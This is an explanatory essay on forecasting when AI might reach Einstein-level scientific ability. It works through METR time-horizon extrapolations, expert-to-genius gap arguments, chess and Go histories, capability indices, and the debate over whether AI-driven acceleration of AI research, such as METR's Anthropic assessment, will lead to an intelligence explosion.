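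## Extending a trend from expert to genius

Forecasters usually arrive at a year such as 2030 by extending a trend. They choose a measure of AI ability that has been rising, fit a growth rate to it, set a threshold for the milestone, and find the date when the trend reaches that threshold. They can do all this without talking to a physicist. Setting the threshold is much harder than the arithmetic, because someone has to estimate, in the units of the measure, how far above a good professional Einstein was.

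### How METR measures a time horizon

The most popular measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
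2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR scores the attempts by fixed criteria.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve has the following form, where b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

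chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)ᵇ)

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and an agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

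### Several growth rates from one set of tests

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. A forecaster can defend any of these, because the longer windows contain more data and the shorter ones reflect how developers build models now.

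By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

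A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that such a pace would not last. It attributed the pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and its developers adjust it toward whatever worked. This training began as a small part of the computing budget, so developers could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and the November figures show no sign of one yet. The argument is still a good reason to give the older seven-month rate some weight when forecasting several years ahead.

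The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is plausible because, as of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

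Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling. This supports extending the trend from recent models, all of which are well past 30 minutes, but there are no data on whether the pattern continues from a week to several years.

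### A worked example

With a growth rate and a threshold, the date follows from one formula:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Suppose that the best AI had a horizon of three hours at 80% success in April 2026, and that general relativity counts as one task that took Einstein from 1907 to 1915. Eight working years of 2,000 hours make 16,000 hours, or 5,333 times the starting horizon. To reach that length, the horizon would have to double about 12.4 times (log₂ of 5,333). This would take about 50 months at four months per doubling, which gives mid-2030, or 87 months at seven months per doubling, which gives mid-2033.

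Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. One reason is that a person who can manage a five-year project can probably manage a ten-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time. The total for n doublings is then:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

For 12.4 doublings this comes to 29 months, or about September 2028. The total can never exceed 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on any task of this kind that people can finish, however long they need. The September 2028 date depends heavily on the 10%, which is a guess. With 5% it would be mid-2029, and with 15%, March 2028. METR compared several curves on data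 up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date.

The November figures change the starting point to 40 hours, presumably at 50% success, since that is METR's usual headline figure. The 80% horizon must be shorter. The last row of the table assumes it is a fifth as long, or eight hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Fast, steady doubling | Seven-month doubling | Fast doubling, each 10% shorter |
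|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours at 80%, April 2026 | 12.4 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 | September 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | 8.6 | June 2029 | December 2031 | September 2028 |
| 8 hours at 80%, November 2026 | 11.0 | March 2030 | April 2033 | December 2028 |

"Fast" means four months in the April row and 3.6 months in the November rows. All nine dates use the same threshold.

### Which errors matter

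Because the formula takes a logarithm, an error in the starting horizon moves the forecast date only a little. A horizon that is 2.3 times too long amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the newest rate. An error in the doubling time moves the date much more because it affects every doubling. From the April starting point, METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give December 2032, September 2030 and April 2029.

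The measure might also overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If both horizons grew at the same rate, a factor of 33 would delay the date by five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, and a slower rate would delay relativity by much more than 18 months.

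Four months at one company is a short record, but other evidence points the same way. METR's tasks are self-contained with clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Einstein's work on gravity was more like the messy tasks, because it had no clear criteria for success until near the end.

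Recent forecasts of progress on METR's own tasks have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the trend to forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The estimate for that model was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the horizon of a working week that METR reported in November supports her conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his own forecasts, which had also continued existing trends, were too low as well. Extrapolation has therefore underestimated progress on the benchmark, but if Naam is right, it has overestimated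 progress in real research, which is what a forecast of a discovery in physics depends on.

### Was relativity an eight-year task?

Einstein spent fewer than 16,000 hours on gravity, since he worked at the patent office until 1909 and thought more about quantum theory for several years afterward. If the true figure was half as large, the forecast date would be only one doubling time earlier.

A more serious difficulty is that METR bases a task's length on the time taken by people who succeed at it, and only one person succeeded at this one. Gunnar Nordström, Max Abraham and Gustav Mie all tried in the same years and failed. Suppose that one able physicist in 200 would have found the theory in eight years. An average over everyone who tried would then be closer to 1,600 years, which adds 7.6 doublings, or a little over two years at the newest rate. But if most physicists would never have found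 the theory, however long they worked, the task would have no finite length for them and the formula would give no date.

A forecaster can only estimate the length of a discovery task if somebody has already made the discovery. Einstein spent some 30 years, or about 60,000 working hours, on a unified theory, but nobody can say how long that task is because nobody has finished it.

METR also counts a task as long only if nobody can split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Several people could have divided up some of Einstein's work, such as testing the sets of equations he tried one after another. Other parts had to happen in order. For example, he learned what the correct equations needed from the failure of the ones he proposed in 1913.

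The proofs of 2026 are the best reason to doubt that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances, which had stood for 80 years. At the time, METR could not yet measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. If the threshold for the conjecture had been the total time people had spent on it, the solution date from the formula would have been years later.

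The success rate may explain part of this. An 80% horizon measures reliability, but for scientific breakthroughs, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out, any success rate at all would be transformative. METR's curve can be used to estimate the chance of a lucky hit. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, b is about 0.86. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the chance of completing a 16,000-hour task is then:

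1 ÷ (1 + 400^0.86) ≈ 0.6%

Taken literally, the curve implies that about one attempt in 175 would already produce general relativity. That estimate isn't credible, because it extends the curve to tasks hundreds of times longer than the model's horizon. GPT-5 also failed every attempt at a third of its tasks, which shows that the attempts aren't independent. But the calculation suggests how a model with a modest horizon could settle a famous problem by making many attempts and using a proof checker to find a correct one. In 1915, however, recognizing a good new theory of gravity was a large part of the work.

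AI may also be bad at judgment. METR's November tests included tasks that depend on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is especially long. If Einstein's advantage was this sort of judgment, extending a curve of task lengths will not show when AI will have it.

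The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that has relied most on time horizons, has reached a similar conclusion about a much easier milestone, which it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than do without it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what horizon the Automated Coder requires, and even "whether any finite value would" be enough, although METR's tasks are mostly about software and the horizon should therefore suit this milestone well.

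Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for the 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The group's model of AI progress now also uses other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. If people who study coding agents full-time can't settle the threshold for a coding agent, the 16,000-hour threshold for relativity is a placeholder.

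### How far is an expert from a genius?

A forecaster could also set task lengths aside and ask how much better than an expert an AI has to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the distance is small, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same case in *Superintelligence* (2014). On a scale of intelligence that includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side, though people tend to picture them at opposite ends. Their brains are about the same size and have the same design. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to human ones, and Einstein's required almost no further change. An AI that took decades to reach the village idiot's level might therefore pass Einstein soon afterward.

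The opposite argument is that rare ability requires far more of whatever produces ability. Billions of people have had a brain of the same basic design as Einstein's, and very few have done work of his rank. A small difference in biology may correspond to an enormous difference in the computing power or data that an AI needs, since developers don't build AI by making small changes to a brain. Even if ability follows a bell curve, an expert who is one in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations above the average, only about halfway to a genius who is one in a billion, at 6.0.

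Science gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A physicist who is slightly better than everyone else may therefore make most of the great discoveries, and the difference in achievement will look far bigger than the difference in ability. This makes Einstein's output weak evidence of how much his ability exceeded that of other physicists. Humans also evolved under little pressure to be good at theoretical physics, so an ordinary brain might need only small adjustments to become very good at it. But developers already train their models hard on mathematics and science, and may have made the easy adjustments.

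### How long machines took in games

AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, tested the idea that the distance is short by looking up how long machines took to cross the range of human ability in particular tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the world champion | 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner to better than the world champion | 38 years |
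| Go | Beginner to better than the world champion | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to top professional | 21 years |
| Naming the objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

In board games, at least, machines did not surpass the best humans soon after matching the worst. That counts against Yudkowsky and Bostrom if their argument is about calendar time. But AI is already well past the beginner's level in science, so only the last part of the progress from worst to best in each game is relevant.

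For chess, ratings make it possible to separate that part. A player's expected score against an opponent who is rated d points higher is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

In 1967 a program called Mac Hack had a rating of roughly 1,500, the level of an average club player. Belle became the first machine to reach master level, 2,200, in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov was rated about 2,800, and the formula gives a master an expected score of 3% against such a player. Machines gained the 700 points from club player to master in 16 years and the 600 points from master to champion in 14 years, a little over 40 points a year in both periods. The step from master to champion was therefore not unusually hard, but it still took more than a decade.

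The opposite argument is right about chess, where a program needed about a thousand times as much computing to play like a champion as to play like a master. Belle, the master-level program, examined about 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue, the champion-level one, examined about 200 million, or 1,250 times as many. Deep Blue also judged positions better, so the last 600 rating points required more than the extra speed.

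In Go, the same progress took five months. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in March 2016. DeepMind had a new method that it could improve quickly, whereas the designers of chess machines had to wait for faster chips.

How large a gap in ability is and how long AI will take to cross it are therefore separate questions. In the mid-2020s, the computing used to train leading models grew more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms roughly tripled what developers got from it each year. At that combined rate of twelvefold a year, a 1,250-fold increase takes a little under three years. If going from a good physicist to an Einstein requires the same increase that separated Deep Blue from Belle, the gap is huge, but AI could still cross it by about 2030. No one knows whether physics resembles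 chess in this respect. One reason for doubt is that a chess program can play as many games as its developers want and find out who won each one.

### Human experts on the same scale as AI

Language models do many tasks, so a single game's rating won't do for them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains how to combine many tests into one scale. A single benchmark compares models well only for a short time, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The statistical model gives each AI a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then adjusts both until they predict the known scores:

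predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here, s measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that have scores on the benchmarks used for each. The resulting scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, ranks models, but its scores don't correspond in any obvious way to levels of human ability.

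General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) added groups of people to the scale by treating each group as one more test-taker. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. AI crossed this range in about three years, compared with decades in chess, which is the strongest support so far for Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The lab expected AI to reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval covers only the uncertainty of the fitted trend. Data on human performance are sparse, and the lab advises treating the date with caution.

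A later version, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, separates kinds of ability and places nine groups of people on the scale. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, AI has probably passed the average human but not human experts. If the trend stays linear, AI will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028. A related project, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, also found almost entirely linear progress. Neither result suggests that progress slows down or speeds up as AI approaches expert level.

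The scale stops at committees of domain experts. Nobody has placed a genius on it, and more data would not make that easy, because the benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. A committee of good physicists can answer nearly all such questions in physics, which leaves little room for anyone to score higher. The index also ranks models without measuring how much better one is than another. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a small increase in score might reflect a very large gain in ability or almost none.

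A forecaster could still extend the scale from expert to genius. On the bell curve, the genius is nearly as far above the expert as the expert is above the average person. AI took about three years to get from the average person to the expert, so at the same speed it would reach the genius around 2028. But that is a date for a one-in-a-billion exam score, and Einstein might not have beaten a well-prepared graduate student on an exam about known physics. The date's agreement with several in the table of time horizons is therefore weak evidence of when AI might match him.

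## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

A fitted growth rate mostly reflects the work of human researchers. The forecasts with the earliest dates add a feedback loop, in which AI does AI research and produces better AI, which then does the research better and faster. If the loop is strong enough, a system with superhuman skill in AI research alone would soon lead to systems with genius in many fields. A forecaster who believes this can estimate when AI will take over AI research and add a few months or years, instead of estimating directly when AI will match Einstein in physics.

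The AI Futures Project has worked out this idea in the most detail. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. By 2027 it can do all the coding, and it reaches superintelligence about a year later, as one of the scenario's writers recounts in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) expresses the idea in equations that anyone can run with their own numbers. Data support only some of the default numbers, and the group calls the others intuitive guesses.

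### Three stages

The model begins with coding. It extrapolates the growth of METR's time horizon to a guessed threshold for the Automated Coder. It raises the growth rate to account for help from AI and the possibility that longer tasks get easier, and lowers it if companies run short of chips, electricity, money or staff.

An AI company with an Automated Coder can code experiments almost instantly, but it still has to decide which ones to run. The second stage automates research taste, the group's term for the judgment involved in setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. This stage is short if AI already has good taste by the time it automates coding, and long if the company has too few chips for its experiments.

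In the third stage AI improves itself. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether better taste, which lets AI learn more from each experiment, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose AI's abilities double in six months, and the next doubling needs 1.6 times as much research. If better taste has meanwhile made research twice as productive, that doubling takes 6 × 1.6 ÷ 2 = 4.8 months, and later ones are shorter still. If the next doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research, it takes 7.5 months, and progress slows until the company gets more computing power.

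| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace all its human researchers, including the best |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
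| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The definition of superintelligence amounts to a formula:

required level = best human + 2 × (best human − median professional)

In chess, the threshold for superintelligence depends heavily on who counts as the median professional. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2,500 and the best human is rated 2,800, superintelligence starts at 3,400, a level the best chess programs passed years ago. If the median professional is a master rated 2,200, it starts at 4,000, which no program has reached. The threshold is even harder to set in physics, which has no rating scale for measuring the gap.

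TED-AI would equal today's top experts, few of whom match von Neumann, so genius in many fields lies somewhere between TED-AI and superintelligence. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three years. Both figures were higher than the model's, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the rest of the economy. But the group admits that the model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, and any forecast of genius in many fields depends on that conversion.

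### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most of the evidence on whether the loop had started came from people's impressions of their own productivity. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting in August. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

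METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their historical rate on well-specified tasks, although it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

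METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, and would by itself make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI.

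Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the published scores and found that they also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump from a larger model would not necessarily recur, so extending it into 2027 as a trend would be a mistake.

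Progress can also speed up because people invent better methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People developed that method, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

If METR is right, though, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

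1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from experiments, which need chips. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so it takes four to nine times the labor to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.
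3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace for several months, researchers might need about ten times their normal productivity.

Cotra notes that this agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Such reports are often too high. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier findings that people overestimate these gains, gave the lowest answers. The survey is a good reason not to treat the figure of 12 as a measurement, though it doesn't refute that figure, because it covered people outside Anthropic, who had weaker models.

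### From one estimate to a date

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new dates for the SAR from six methods.

| Method | How it works | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Labor uplift | Extends staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
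| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing effect of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

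All the authors now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so the overall chances are lower.

The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most rely on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic, so if that company is unusual or its index is misleading, most of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. Davidson's model assumes that the feedback loop is strong, which is the main point in dispute.

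The February date needs particular caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Filtering for that speedup would therefore keep fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures. Those futures might describe the real world well, but an outcome to which the model gave such a low probability is also a sign that the model is wrong, and filtering can't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May makes the date later.

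The group has been wrong in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. In December 2025 the group's new model pushed its forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. METR's estimate contradicts that change. By the following April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group deserves credit for publishing its errors, but these swings suggest far more uncertainty than the cluster of dates in 2027 does.

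Other forecasters give later dates or lower odds. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat research taste as a separate skill, and it came out in February, nine months before METR's findings at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the new evidence seriously and still puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%.

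### Testing research taste directly

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured research taste by giving eight open-ended AI research tasks to AI models and 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Keeping the coding agent fixed meant that a model couldn't score well just by being a better programmer.

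Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human attempt on each task. AI's efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the models would have matched the best human attempts less than four months earlier. This result is better evidence for the second stage of the AI Futures Model than any staff survey, and it weakens the view that AI can write code but can't decide what to try.

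It doesn't show that the SAR has arrived. Eight tasks is a small sample, and the best of 24 recruits may be much weaker than the best researcher at a leading company. The testers also supplied the tasks, whereas research taste includes choosing a research direction that proves useful a year later. METR's researchers found nothing useful among the new tests that models designed for them. AI may already be better than people at choosing the next experiment but worse at choosing what to study.

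### Why the gain might have a ceiling

AI research, like physics, has parts that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and coding, and 20 are waiting for experiments to finish on the chips. If AI does the 80 days of work in eight, the project takes 28 days and is 3.6 times as fast. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 20 days. With 20% of the work fixed, the whole can go at most five times faster. The general formula is:

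overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (fixed share + remaining share ÷ its speed-up)

Cotra's square-root rule has no such ceiling, because more labor can always partly make up for a shortage of chips. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Speed-up of the researchers' work | 20% of the work fixed | 50% of the work fixed | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
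| 100 times | 4.8 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 times | 2.0 times | 32 times |

At ten times, where Cotra thinks Anthropic is now, the results differ by at most a factor of two, and nobody has measured the pace well enough to tell them apart. At a thousand times, they differ by a factor of 16. So even good data about 2026 can't show whether an explosion will follow.

Even with a ceiling of five, ten years of progress could take only two. The ceiling can also rise. If better taste cuts the computing that experiments need by a factor of 2.3, as in TasteVal, the 20 days of waiting become 8.7, and the project can go up to 11.5 times faster. Lifland similarly expects companies with vast amounts of AI labor to move toward research that needs fewer chips. But some experiments can't shrink much, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the company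 has to train the large one to find out.

### The case against an explosion

By contrast, Google DeepMind, another leading company, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

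Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been describing later progress or using the term broadly. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising steadily. AI would then be making a real contribution that the straight line doesn't show, but progress would still be steady rather than explosive.

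METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers. This and DeepMind's report both suggest that either Anthropic is ahead of the industry or its index exaggerates the change. METR's finding deserves more weight because it is an outside assessment, but DeepMind's report is useful because it describes a company that AI Futures largely ignored when setting its new dates.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings but then grew uncomfortable with that position. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute for experiments is budgeted separately and is a likely cause. A company that gives its researchers many more chips for experiments will make faster progress even if AI contributes nothing new, but that speedup will end when the company can't get more chips. METR's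 80% estimate implies that AI plays a larger role, and the published evidence can't settle the disagreement.

Tadepalli also objects that evidence about automating AI research doesn't bear on the step from the SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines usually accept that AI will get good at AI research, but they doubt that it will then master fields where data are slow to collect. METR's report should change their date for the SAR, but it gives them no reason to change their view of the later step.

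The researcher Ege Erdil puts the median for full automation at 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 27 debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. He had argued for long timelines before, mostly on three grounds:

- **Chips and ideas grew together.** Researchers found better algorithms while their supply of chips was growing several-fold a year. That history can't show how much a huge number of AI researchers would discover with a fixed supply.
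- **New abilities have needed far more computing.** AI went from playing games to using language to reasoning as companies multiplied the computing behind it. They can't keep multiplying it at that rate, because chips and power plants take years to build and spending can't outgrow the economy for long.
- **Jobs contain many skills that AI lacks.** Each time AI masters what looked like the last hard skill, people notice others that they had taken for granted.

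The point about chips seems strongest, because it explains why the early part of the loop could happen without leading to an explosion. The point about missing skills matters more for full automation than for genius, so someone can share Erdil's median of 2040 and still expect single-field genius much earlier. His 20% also means the two sides disagree less than their dates suggest.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in July 2026 that an explosion is possible but unlikely. In his view, AI research depends partly on spotting important conceptual problems and inventing new architectures, but people who expect an explosion tend to treat it as mostly programming or hill-climbing (making many small changes and keeping whatever raises a score). He saw no sign that AI could produce ideas like the rare ones behind AI itself, such as connectionism, the proposal to build intelligence from networks of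 simple units. Even if AI could do everything human researchers do, he thinks progress might level off as problems grew more complex or research reached fundamental limits.

TasteVal has since weakened part of this argument, because choosing experiments was one of the abilities Ord thought AI had not demonstrated. It didn't test whether AI could produce a new idea as important as connectionism. Whether that matters depends on whether hill-climbing, through many small improvements, is enough to reach the SAR. If it is, AI could get there without a great idea and perhaps have the great ideas afterward. Ord's median for transformative AI, which would at least double the pace of science, is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century, so he doesn't rule out the early dates.

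### What to watch in 2027

The two sides expect different things to happen within a year, which is unusual for a dispute about AI timelines.

| Observation | Favors an explosion | Favors a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's progress | Climbs to three or four times the old rate | Stays near twice the old rate, or falls back |
| Pace across all developers | Rises from 1.4 times to 2 or more, and DeepMind's index bends upward | Stays near 1.4, and DeepMind's index stays on its line |
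| Progress when computing for experiments grows slowly | Continues to speed up | Slows down too |
| DeepMind's code changes that need a person | Fall far below 88% | Stay near 88% |
| Research taste | AI picks research directions that pay off months later | AI leads only on short tasks that people set |
| Hiring | A leading company stops hiring researchers because AI does the work better | Companies still compete for the best researchers |

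The row on computing for experiments is the most informative, because it could distinguish Tadepalli's explanation from METR's. It is also the hardest to observe, since companies rarely publish how they divide their chips between training and experiments.

The filtered model will be tested first. If no company has anything like an SAR by the summer of 2027, more than half of the futures that passed the filter will have been wrong. If progress stays at twice the old rate through December, that would be evidence against a strong loop, but not against the group's straight-line method, which puts the SAR in 2027 even if progress doesn't speed up any further.

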